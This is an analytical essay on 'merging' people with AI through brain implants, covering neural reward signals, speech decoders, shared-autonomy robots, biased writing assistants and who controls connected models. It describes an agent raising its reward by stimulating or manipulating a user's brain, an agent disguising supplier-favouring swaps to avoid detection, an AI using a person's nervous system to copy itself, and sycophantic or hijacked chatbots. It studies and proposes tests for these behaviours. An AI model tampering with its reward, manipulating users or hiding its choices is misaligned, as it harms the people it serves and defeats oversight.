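Iturrate and colleagues describe the error signal as a response to actions that don't match the person's expectations, which is not the same as disapproval. If a dieter expects cake on Fridays, the cake may produce no error signal, while a salad might. An agent trained on this signal alone could learn to be very predictable. That is useful in a robot arm, but a person may also want to be surprised or occasionally contradicted.

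One possible solution is to look deeper, for the place where the brain stores what the person values. niplav doubts that such a place exists, citing a 2021 paper by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv. They question whether the brain routinely represents value as economists understand it, on a single scale where cake can be compared with health. Many neurons do respond more strongly to things people prefer, but Hayden and Niv think there are other explanations. For example, people might learn directly what to do in each kind of situation, without calculating what each option is worth.

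If Hayden and Niv are right, even a perfect implant could not find a ready-made list of a person's values to copy into a model. This is a bigger problem for value learning than for training on reactions, because a model could learn from reactions much as Hayden and Niv suggest people learn, by repeating what went well. But it would then pick up the person's habits, including any the person was trying to break.

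### Raising the reward by changing the person

Implants that can stimulate the brain make this kind of training more dangerous. Suppose an agent's reward is an approval signal between 0 and 10, recorded from the customer's brain. Choosing the groceries well earns it 7. If it can also stimulate the brain, a pulse that produces the feeling of approval might earn it 10, whatever groceries it chose. The agent wouldn't need to plan this or understand what it was doing, because training reinforces whatever the agent did before a high reward. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains, but in this example the agent would control the stimulation of the person's brain.

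The comparison with the limbic system fails here. People can't decide to stop being hungry, which is one reason the cortex plans meals. Drugs get around this, but most of the time the cortex has to act in the world to get its rewards. A two-way implant would let the AI layer change hunger and reward signals directly, which the cortex mostly can't do.

Even without stimulating the brain, an agent could earn more approval by lowering the person's standards. In the version of merging where a person rates possible outcomes for the AI, an agent that only displays words and pictures could do this gradually, perhaps by showing the person worse alternatives each week.

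niplav also considers a more extreme danger, in which an AI with access to someone's nervous system takes control of them and uses them to set up more copies of itself. Engineers could limit the device to a few bits and particular regions of the brain, but niplav points out that this would make the connection less useful. It might not be safe either, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments.

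Developers could reduce the incentive by training the model only on reactions recorded while the implant was not stimulating the brain, although the effects of earlier stimulation might persist. They could also use an assistance game, in which the model's goal is to satisfy what the person values and the signal is evidence of that. The model would then gain nothing by faking the signal, provided that training produced that goal. Or they could score the model against preferences the person recorded before the connection. That would protect people from manipulation, but it would also penalise the model for following new preferences that the person had adopted for good reasons.

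### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this idea with EEG caps and the supplier-favouring grocery agent from the proposed bandwidth experiment. For several weeks, one group of customers' brain signals would adjust the agent's weights, with no other reward. A second group would train an identical agent by pressing buttons to approve or reject its choices, and a third would use one that did not learn. The agent would have chances to swap products openly, to disguise swaps, and to make them in orders that the customers never reviewed.

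If brain signals can change a model's goals, the agent's preference for the supplier should fade in all of these cases, including the orders nobody reviewed, and should not return when the caps come off. If it fades only where customers could see the swaps, the agent has learned to avoid getting caught. If pressing buttons works equally well, the change comes from the customers' feedback, and reading that feedback from the brain adds only convenience. The researchers should then repeat the test with a more capable agent, which might also be better at disguising its choices.

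They would also need to measure the customers' preferences. Each customer would list their favourite brands before and after the study, on paper and without the agent's help. If the supplier's brand became more popular among customers whose agents learned from their brain signals than among those whose agents did not learn at all, the agents would have raised their rewards partly by changing what those customers liked.

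## Whose intent comes out of today's implants and writing assistants

Software already supplies part of what some people do, say or write. Cursor implants leave nearly everything to the person. Speech implants use a language model to settle on the words, robot copilots predict what the person is reaching for, and chatbots write whole replies. The more the software supplies, the more its own tendencies can affect the result, and the harder it is to tell whose intent the result reflects.

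### Cursors

Cursor decoders in brain implants are the best evidence that advocates of merging have. Engineers choose the movements used to train a decoder, so they know where the person meant to move the cursor and can reward the decoder only for sending it there.

Today's implants work well, though slowly. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives an average of 39 correct characters a minute for paralysed people typing with a cursor, and a maximum of 40.5 without autocorrection. People typing on a smartphone manage about 115. Even so, several participants could use an ordinary tablet to write emails, chat and search the web. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead decoded finger movements, which a person with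 paralysis used to fly a quadcopter in a game.

Even a cursor decoder can bias the movement it produces. Many use a Kalman filter, a formula that combines the latest brain signal with a prediction based on how the cursor has been moving. Suppose the filter gives the prediction a weight of 0.6 and the signal 0.4, and the cursor is moving right at a speed of 10 when the person decides to go left at 10. The next speed is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the cursor is still drifting right. One step later it is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, and the cursor has turned. The filter delayed the turn by a fraction of a second, and the person could see the delay.

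Implant users' success with cursors is weak evidence that people would stay in control of an AI agent because, unlike a cursor decoder, an agent chooses what to do. But it shows that people stay in control when they steer continuously and can see every mistake.

### Speech implants and the likeliest sentence

Implant systems use language models when the brain signal alone leaves too many errors. In one study that the same review describes, a paralysed man imagined writing letters with a pen and reached 90 characters a minute. The decoder got 94% of the letters right as he wrote, and autocorrection raised this to more than 99%. If the errors fall at random, a five-letter word comes out right about 73% of the time at 94% accuracy and about 95% at 99%.

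Speech decoders rely on language models more heavily. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card, Wairagkar and colleagues implanted 256 electrodes in a man in his forties with ALS, whose speech most listeners could no longer understand. Every 80 milliseconds, their decoder picked the speech sound he was most likely attempting. One language model assembled the sounds into words, and two more turned the words into the most likely English sentence.

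On the second day of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got 90.2% of words right. With more training data it reached 97.5%, and it was still that accurate more than eight months after surgery. The man communicated at 31.6 words a minute, compared with 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. Earlier speech implants were much less accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists one that got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. Language models don't account for all of the improvement, because the earlier system used them too, and Card and colleagues had doubled the number of electrodes in the most useful area.

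Choosing the most likely sentence usually helps, but it works against someone who means something unusual. Suppose the man wants to order a toy bear and tries to say "Put a bear in the basket." The lips make nearly the same movement for *b* and *p*, and Card and colleagues found that their decoder tended to confuse sounds that people produce in similar ways. Say the brain signal favours "bear" over "pear" by 5 to 1, while the language model gives "pear" 40 times the probability of "bear" in a sentence about a basket. Together they favour "pear" by 8 to 1. The system would choose "bear" only if the brain signal favoured it by more than 40 to 1.

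The mistake also looks like a normal sentence, so only the man would know that he hadn't meant a pear. A decoder without a language model might print something garbled, which would alert anyone reading it. The man could use an eye tracker to mark a sentence as wrong or to spell out a word the decoder had missed, such as an unusual name.

Card and colleagues also tried to check what he had meant during free conversation, when he had no set sentence to say. They could confirm his meaning for 925 of the 1,189 sentences (77.8%) from the early sessions by asking him, looking at the context or examining the decoded sounds. In those 925 sentences, 3.7% of the words were wrong, though they think this figure may be too high. In one session they went through all 43 sentences with him and found that 2.5% of the 873 words were wrong.

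That is strong evidence that the man's intent usually came through. The evidence is weaker for unusual sentences, because a researcher who uses context to work out what someone meant will also favour the ordinary reading. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, later reported 99% accuracy over two years, which leaves even less room for this kind of error.

A more capable language model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot. The man's language models had very little freedom because they could only choose among sentences that matched the sounds. An operating system that "interprets intent", which OpenAI hopes to see in future brain interfaces, would have far more freedom.

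### Copilots that guess the target

In brain-interface research, a copilot is an AI system that infers what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one that Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and their colleagues tested on four people, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. The participants wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second AI system used a camera to follow the movements, infer the participant's goal and help them reach it.

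In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. He could not do the block task alone, but with the copilot he finished in about six and a half minutes and succeeded 93% of the time.

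This is a gain from letting AI interpret a poor signal, but the researchers chose the targets, the blocks and the final positions, and told participants to aim for them. The copilot had to work out which of a few sensible aims a person had at each moment. It was never tested with someone who wanted something else, such as to push a block off the table, and the review lists environments with unknown targets as future work.

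Roboticists have studied what happens then, mostly with joysticks. They call the arrangement shared autonomy, and Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, give the usual formula:

movement = β × (what the robot would do) + (1 − β) × (what the person commands)

The number β runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot has it. Robots usually raise β as they become more confident about the person's goal. Suppose the person steers left at a speed of 1 and the robot's own command is to go right at the same speed. If β is 0.3, the arm moves left at 0.4. If β is 0.7, it moves right at 0.4, against the person's command.

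The person is most likely to lose control when the robot is confident and wrong. Standard versions of shared autonomy start with a list of possible goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that the choice of this list is critical, because the robot considers no other goals. Jonnavittula and Losey use the example of someone steering a wheelchair-mounted arm towards a fridge that isn't on the list. The robot can't help, even after the person has opened the fridge a hundred times. The result could be worse if a cup on the list stood next to the fridge, because the robot might infer that the person wanted the cup and pull the arm towards it.

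Their own robot learns from repetition. It compares the person's movements with earlier sessions, copies what the person did before if they match, and hands back control if they don't. In simulations and a user study, it did as well as existing methods on goals those methods were given in advance, and better than other learning methods on new tasks. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a similar system, which gives the person full control if none of its known goals would explain their input.

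Giving control back to a person respects their intent but may not be enough to carry it out. The paralysed man in the UCLA study failed at the task when he had full control of the arm. People with better signals would lose less by taking full control.

### When the robot prefers something else

In all of these systems the robot tries to help with the person's own goal, even if it misjudges what that is. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) instead gave the robot a goal that could conflict with the person's, because people sometimes choose badly, for example by picking up an object in a way that makes it slip. In the task, 51 people used a joystick to have a robotic arm clear bottles from a table, and the robot treated one bottle as the better choice. If a person headed for the other one, the robot could try to change their mind by moving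 towards its own choice.

The robot's decision to persist depended on its estimate of the person's adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal when it disagreed with them. The researchers also gave the robot a penalty for disagreeing. In a simplified version, the robot gets 10 for the better bottle and 6 for the person's choice, each bottle is ten steps away, and the robot loses 1 for every step of disagreement.

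- If the person gives in after two steps, insisting is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the robot, so it insists.
- If the person never gives in, insisting is worth 10 − 10 = 0, and the robot does better to comply and get 6.
- Without the penalty, insisting is always worth 10, and the robot ignores the person.

The researchers point out that this last result is a feature of shared autonomy. When two people carry a table, neither can get far if the other pulls the opposite way. But a joystick moves nothing by itself, so a robot designed only to complete the task could ignore it. An AI agent could likewise ignore the person it acts for. Stubborn users kept their choice in this system because its designers penalized the robot for overruling them.

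The robot that tried to change people's minds performed significantly better than one that followed their preferences, and people still trusted it highly. That is encouraging if the robot is right about the bottle, as the researchers assumed. But people's trust did not depend on the robot doing what they had first wanted, so a connected model with a worse goal might keep its user's trust too.

People care about control for its own sake. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control through a brain interface, yet users preferred more control. Developers who listened to these users would have a reason to keep β low, even if that made the system somewhat slower.

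### A chatbot that drafts the replies

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. He types by using the implant to move a cursor, and he has also used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft his posts on X. Tangermann quotes his explanation in *Nonverbal Elon Stan*: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

He also has an app that listens to the people around him and uses Grok 3 to offer replies, according to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. He picks one, and a computer-generated copy of his old voice speaks it. When a friend needed a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the AI suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith said the app was not perfect, "but it keeps me in the conversation".

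If the app offers four replies, picking one conveys 2 bits. Typing a 20-word reply conveys about 100 bits, at the rate of one bit per letter that Zheng and Meister use for English. By this rough measure, Smith supplied about 2% of the reply, and the rest came from Grok and the conversation it had as input.

Smith's replies may still express his intent even though he supplies only a small share of the bits, because people often recognise what they wanted to say when someone else says it. But he can only pick from what the app offers. If he disagrees with a friend and all four suggested replies agree with the friend, he has to type his own at cursor speed, and the conversation may have moved on by the time he finishes. The person who wants a fridge that isn't on the robot's list has much the same problem, except that Grok writes Smith a new list every time.

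These accounts come from one enthusiastic user. Nobody has measured how often Smith would have said something different without the app, or whether its suggestions have changed what he thinks. Several studies have examined that question in people without implants.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They assigned people at random to write without help, with an assistant that favoured social media, or with one that opposed it. When a writer paused, the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word, replace with another suggestion or ignore.

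The researchers slanted the model without changing its weights. They added a hidden instruction before each person's text, telling the model to explain why social media was good, or bad. This worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side, when the model followed the writer's opinion instead. So they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, and 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested supported the intended view. This supports both sides of the argument about merging, because the model went along with its user by default, but whoever wrote the hidden instructions could easily override that.

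Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that it was good for society, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. When the researchers later asked people for their own opinion, 35% of the unassisted group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by a similar amount.

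Both shifts in opinion were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had also picked a subject on which few people have entrenched views, and deliberately used a strong slant to see what was possible. The effect might not be measurable with a milder slant or with writers who hold firmer views.

Later studies have covered weightier subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments (the researchers made their plans public beforehand) with 2,582 people. The opinions participants gave afterwards had moved towards the position their assistant favoured. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' report on the study, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Many people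 already have views on the death penalty, so the effect is not limited to subjects they have barely considered.

Conversation can have an influence too. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) assigned Republicans and Democrats to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them about any bias. The participants then gave opinions on political topics and divided up a budget. The study concluded that biased models can influence political decisions, though it used lesser-known topics, partly to limit the effect of prior opinions.

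*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports how often people abandoned their own answers in a nonpolitical task. Participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it 32.72% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

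People kept their own answer in about two thirds of the disagreements. They had reason to give way in the rest, because the researchers had told them that the AI had been trained for the task, and many of the groups were hard to judge. But the AI was biased, and working with it made the participants more biased.

### Approval and the off switch

Advocates of merging can reply that people approve what these systems produce, and can switch them off if they dislike the results. Approval does give people some control. Card's participant could reject a sentence before anyone acted on it. In the experiment on social media, people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

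The assistant influenced what people wrote even when they took longer to write it. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The assistant shifted the score by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Taking more time may have reduced its influence, although the people who took longer might have been harder to influence anyway.

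Most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of the people it agreed with noticed, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. More than half of the people it disagreed with called it balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. Having to approve suggestions protects people only from output they recognise as wrong, and these suggestions mostly seemed fine to them.

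The shift also began with the first sentence and stayed about the same throughout. If good arguments had persuaded people, it should have grown as they read more of them. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. If so, the act of approving a sentence could be what influences people, and someone who speaks an AI's suggested replies all day in their own voice would be more exposed than someone writing one post.

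An off switch has a similar weakness, because turning off an assistant would not immediately restore a person's earlier opinions. The survey still found an effect after people had finished writing with the assistant. The researchers measured it only once, shortly afterwards, so it may fade within days.

People with paralysis would also lose a lot by switching off. Card's participant would have dropped from 31.6 words a minute to 6.3, and the paralysed man in the UCLA study would have lost the use of the robotic arm. An able-bodied person could stop using a connected model and go back to a keyboard. They would lose little today, but they might lose more if, as Phoenix predicts, people eventually need an implant to compete for work.

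A slant is probably harder to notice in a far more capable model. GPT-3 offered opinions about social media, which almost anyone can evaluate, and most people missed the slant. Users have much less chance of judging the result when a model drafts a contract or moves their savings. They could ask a second model to check the first, which might work well if the two did not share the same slant.

### Counting whose preference wins

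Researchers could measure this directly by giving a model a known preference that conflicts with the user's and counting how often each one prevails. Each participant would first write down on paper what they wanted in a few hundred small decisions, such as which brand to buy, how to answer an invitation, or which side to take on a local issue. Researchers would then instruct the model to favour a different option in half of the decisions and to follow the user in the rest. Participants would make the decisions in three ways: by steering a cursor, by choosing from the model's suggestions, and by delegating the whole task to an agent.

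People change their minds for many reasons, so some participants would need to use an unslanted model for comparison. Suppose people using the unslanted model end up with the option they had written down in 85 out of 100 conflicts, and people using the slanted one do so in 65. The slant would then have changed the outcome in about 20 of every 100 conflicts. A person's approval shouldn't count as evidence that any of those 20 choices were their own, since the slant might have affected that approval too. Instead, the researchers could reveal the slant a month later and offer the choices again. Anyone who still preferred the option the slant favored might have received good advice.

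Jakesch and colleagues could not count wins in this way because they did not record each person's opinion before the task. They worried that people would feel committed to an opinion they had already stated, so they compared groups instead. Asking people about hundreds of decisions a few weeks ahead would reduce that problem, because few would remember their answers.

Most participants could use keyboards, and a smaller group with implants could make the same decisions to show whether the interface changes anything. Neuralink has more than 30 participants, and 30 people facing 40 conflicts each would give 1,200 results. If the person's intent governs a joint system, the model's wins should stay near zero in all three ways of working, including delegation, and should not rise with a stronger preference or a more capable model. If they rise as the person delegates more, the cursor results don't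 carry over to agents. If implant users lose to the model as often as keyboard users do, their closer connection to it has not protected them.

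## Who trains, updates and controls the connected model

Jakesch and colleagues slanted their writing assistant with hidden instructions alone. The supplier of a connected model could slant it for all its users at once, and could also retrain the model, replace it or shut it down.

### From training data to shutdown

Different companies already hold these powers in Neuralink's Grok prototype. Neuralink makes the implant, the decoder and the app, and xAI makes Grok. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

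The model's developer makes the earliest choices, selecting the pretraining text months or years before the model receives a signal from anyone's brain. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a customer can't work out from a list of sources which grocery brands the model will favour.

The developer then decides what to reward in post-training. Some companies publish the behaviour they are aiming for, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, so anyone can read it and object. Training can still fail to produce that behaviour. Users contribute ratings, but the developer decides how much each rating counts.

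A connected model could have two system prompts, one from its developer and one from the device maker. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of a business building on the model, then the user's. If the device maker tells the model to order only from a particular shop, the user probably can't overrule it. Most companies don't show users these prompts.

The device maker also decides how brain activity becomes an instruction. Until recently, participants in Neuralink's speech trial started and stopped the decoder with a physical button. Chip describes a new feature that detects from brain activity when someone wants to speak. This helps people who can no longer press a button, but it also means that a program, rather than the person, now starts the decoder.

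Neuralink's engineers tested the prototype during a 72-hour session at the participant's home, according to a Russian news report, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). They also added a display of the implant's signals, which should help them improve the decoding models. The participant could presumably report problems to the engineers on the spot, whereas a customer of a commercial product would get updates from engineers they never met.

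The table shows roughly how much say users would have at each step if connected models came on the same terms as today's chatbots and phones.

| Step | Who decides | Can the user see it? | Can the user refuse or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Model developer | A summary at most | Only by using another model |
| Post-training rewards | Model developer | Only the stated aims, if the developer publishes them | Only by using another model |
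| System prompt | Model developer and device maker | Only if they publish it | Only where it leaves the user a choice |
| Decoder and device software | Device maker | The decoded words, if the device shows them | The user can correct words and change some settings |
| Updates | Either company | Often only by noticing a difference | The user can sometimes delay one but can seldom go back |
| Shutdown | Either company | Yes | The user can stop early but can't keep the service running |

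Users have the most control over individual results, but by then the model's learned goals have already shaped them. Users could realistically switch to another model if implants worked with any model, as a keyboard does.

A connected model may eventually receive a person's thoughts without their first being put into words. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains leaving OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text using sensors outside the head. In a scenario set in 2027, Bashkansky finds the labels confusing on some plots made by an OpenAI agent. Conduit's model turns that confusion into a request to relabel the legend, and an automatic setting sends it to the agent. By 2030 in the same scenario, AI companies train their models to take Conduit's encoded signals directly, with no decoded text in between.

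Bashkansky calls this future optimistic but highly plausible. It would be convenient, but users could no longer compare what the decoder sent with what they had meant. If the agent did something odd, neither users nor regulators could easily tell which company's model had caused it.

### Who owns the companies

Separate companies can keep each other in check. A device maker that buys its model from a supplier can compare that model with others and drop it if it misbehaves. The two best-known pairings of a brain-interface company with an AI developer offer less of this protection, because in each pairing one person has a leading role at both companies.

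SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* puts his share of SpaceX at about 42% of the equity and 82% of the votes, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts his voting share at 84%. Either voting share is enough to win almost any shareholder vote. Neuralink has raised its own money, most recently $650 million in June 2025, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026).

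SpaceX is considering a merger with Tesla. UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* reports that independent directors at both companies must evaluate the terms, because Musk's conflict of interest prevents him from setting them alone. Their review protects shareholders, but nobody has a comparable job protecting people whose Neuralink implant connects to Grok.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 at a valuation of roughly $850 million, according to press reports collected by TechInformed. OpenAI invested an unknown amount, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, and promised to help the company build AI models. Reports conflict on whether Altman put in his own money. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an earlier *Financial Times* report that he would not invest, while Infobae's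 *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) lists him as a participant in the round.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May about possible conflicts between OpenAI's investments and his own. As an example, it cited press reports that Altman had put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. The committee asked for documents on how OpenAI handles such conflicts. It did not mention Merge Labs, and its concern was the inflated value of companies rather than whose interests a connected model would serve.

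Investing in an implant company does not necessarily bring access to its data or control of its device. OpenAI's start-up fund has also backed Coherence Neuro, which is developing an implant to detect and treat brain tumours. Its chief executive says the contracts don't give OpenAI any brain or health data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). Doctors will be able to adjust the implant's electrical stimulation remotely or let the device do it automatically. This makes sense for a tumour, where doctor and patient want the same result, and it shows that a company already plans to allow remote control of a device that writes to the brain.

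If the same person leads both the company that makes an implant and the company that supplies its model, he can't easily blame the supplier when something goes wrong. But he also has less reason to tell customers that a rival's model would serve them better.

### When one change reaches every user

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In two accounts published over the following week, the company admitted that the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

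OpenAI traced the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well in automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

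The episode gives a reason to doubt that a connected model would come to share people's goals by learning from their reactions. The reactions came from a very large number of real users, and most were presumably sincere, yet the model became more pleasing and gave worse advice. An implant that recorded how pleased people felt would not have detected the problem either, because the flattery pleased them.

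Users could not restore the earlier version themselves. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April, which reduced the flattery. The next day it began returning everyone to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Grok's two failures in 2025 came from its instructions, with no change to the model's weights. In May the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

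In July the bot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had added old instructions to the prompt. The instructions were to match the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging, and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to repeat extremist views from the conversation. xAI removed them and again published the revised prompt.

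Matching the user's tone, which a developer might expect to keep an AI close to the user's intent, made xAI's bot worse whenever the people around it were hateful. Publishing the bot's prompts helped outsiders see what it was supposed to do, but it didn't prevent the July failure, which came less than two months after xAI promised to publish them.

The companies fixed all three problems quickly because they controlled the model centrally, but that control had also let the problems reach so many people. If the model had been acting through implants, users might have spent days with an agent that encouraged their impulses and then carried them out.

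### When the maker withdraws support

The Argus II was a retinal implant that gave some sight to people blinded by a rare eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed them to 60 electrodes in the eye. Users saw flashes and patterns of light, which helped some of them find a doorway. Its maker, Second Sight, won US approval for it in 2013, and about 350 people received the company's implants.

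Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020, when it was running out of money. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported on the users in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. When one man's processor broke, the company could no longer repair or replace it, and he got a spare through other patients and doctors. Another user expected software improvements that never came. If the external parts failed, users had to choose between leaving a non-working implant in their eye and having surgery to remove it.

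Second Sight's financial trouble harmed Argus II users. The device had no learned goals to align, and the company never turned it against them. Someone who relied on an implant to speak or work would have more to lose. They would also depend on both the implant's maker and the AI model's developer, since a working decoder would be of limited use if the developer shut down its service.

Rita Leggett's experience is closer to merging. She joined an Australian trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, which recorded her brain activity and warned her of epileptic seizures. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, as advocates of merging predict, but this gave her no say over the device. The company ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant in 2013, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook described her case in 2023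 and asked whether taking away such a device could violate a person's human rights.

### What the rules cover

The FDA regulates implants as medical devices and, according to TechInformed, has guidance specifically for brain implants for people with paralysis or amputations. For products that use AI, the agency finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The manufacturer submits a plan with its device, describing which changes it expects to make to the AI software, how it will test them, and what harm they could do. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided the device keeps its intended use.

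This would suit decoder updates well. A company might plan to retrain its decoder on new recordings and release only versions that get more words right. Neuralink's implant is not on sale, so for now changes to it fall under the rules for clinical trials. An agent like Grok is harder to fit in, because the FDA might treat it as ordinary software that the implant happens to control. If the FDA counted it as part of the device, it would ask whether the device was safe and effective for its purpose, and an agent that completed orders reliably while favouring one supplier could pass.

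Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have privacy laws that cover neural data, but none of these laws governs what a company trains a connected model to do. Colorado's, which the governor signed in April 2024, classifies neural data as sensitive, so companies generally need a person's consent to use it. An implant user there might be able to stop a company from training a model on their brain signals. However, the law's definition covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people, which may exclude much of what a decoder records. California's law took effect in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026, and the four laws define neural data differently.

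Laws on neural data may cover only part of the chain from the electrodes to the AI agent. Recordings from the electrodes are clearly neural data. But by the time an instruction reaches the agent, it is text much like what someone might type, such as a request to order groceries, and a company could argue that the law no longer covers it.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns about products that influence behaviour or encourage addiction. A government could use it as a basis for rules on connected models, but it isn't binding. It also focuses on technology's effects on people and sets no test for the goals an AI model has learned.

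The EU AI Act comes closest to covering a model's goals. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's introductory text mentions brain-machine interfaces as something that could make such manipulation easier. An agent that used an implant to make its user approve of a ruinous purchase would probably break this rule, but nudging the user towards slightly more expensive cereal probably wouldn't cause enough harm to break it.

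The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. Its introductory text lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to consider. A more detailed code of practice from July 2025 includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks developers must examine, and lists a model's tendency to act against human intent as a possible cause. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026.

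At least one law in force addresses learned goals, but only where they could cause large-scale harm. A regulator applying it would look for a model that might escape human control, and would have no reason to ask whether the model served a particular person with an implant.

Further duties for "high-risk" AI would help individual users more. Developers would have to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule it, stop it and avoid trusting it too readily. AI in many medical devices counts as high-risk. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission has also proposed handling medical devices mainly under their own legislation, so the duties as written may never apply to implants.

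### Whether merging would spread the power

Musk answers worries about corporate control by arguing that merging would reduce it. In 2018 he told Axios that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. He had made a similar point to Urban when he imagined a planet of equally powerful people keeping a bad Superman in check.

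This is a good argument for wide access, but it confuses access with control. The spread of chatbots gives it some support, since hundreds of millions of people now use models close to the best that companies sell. But all of ChatGPT's users had access to GPT-4o in April 2025, and OpenAI alone changed it for them in two days. The company acknowledged afterwards that one default couldn't reflect everyone's preferences.

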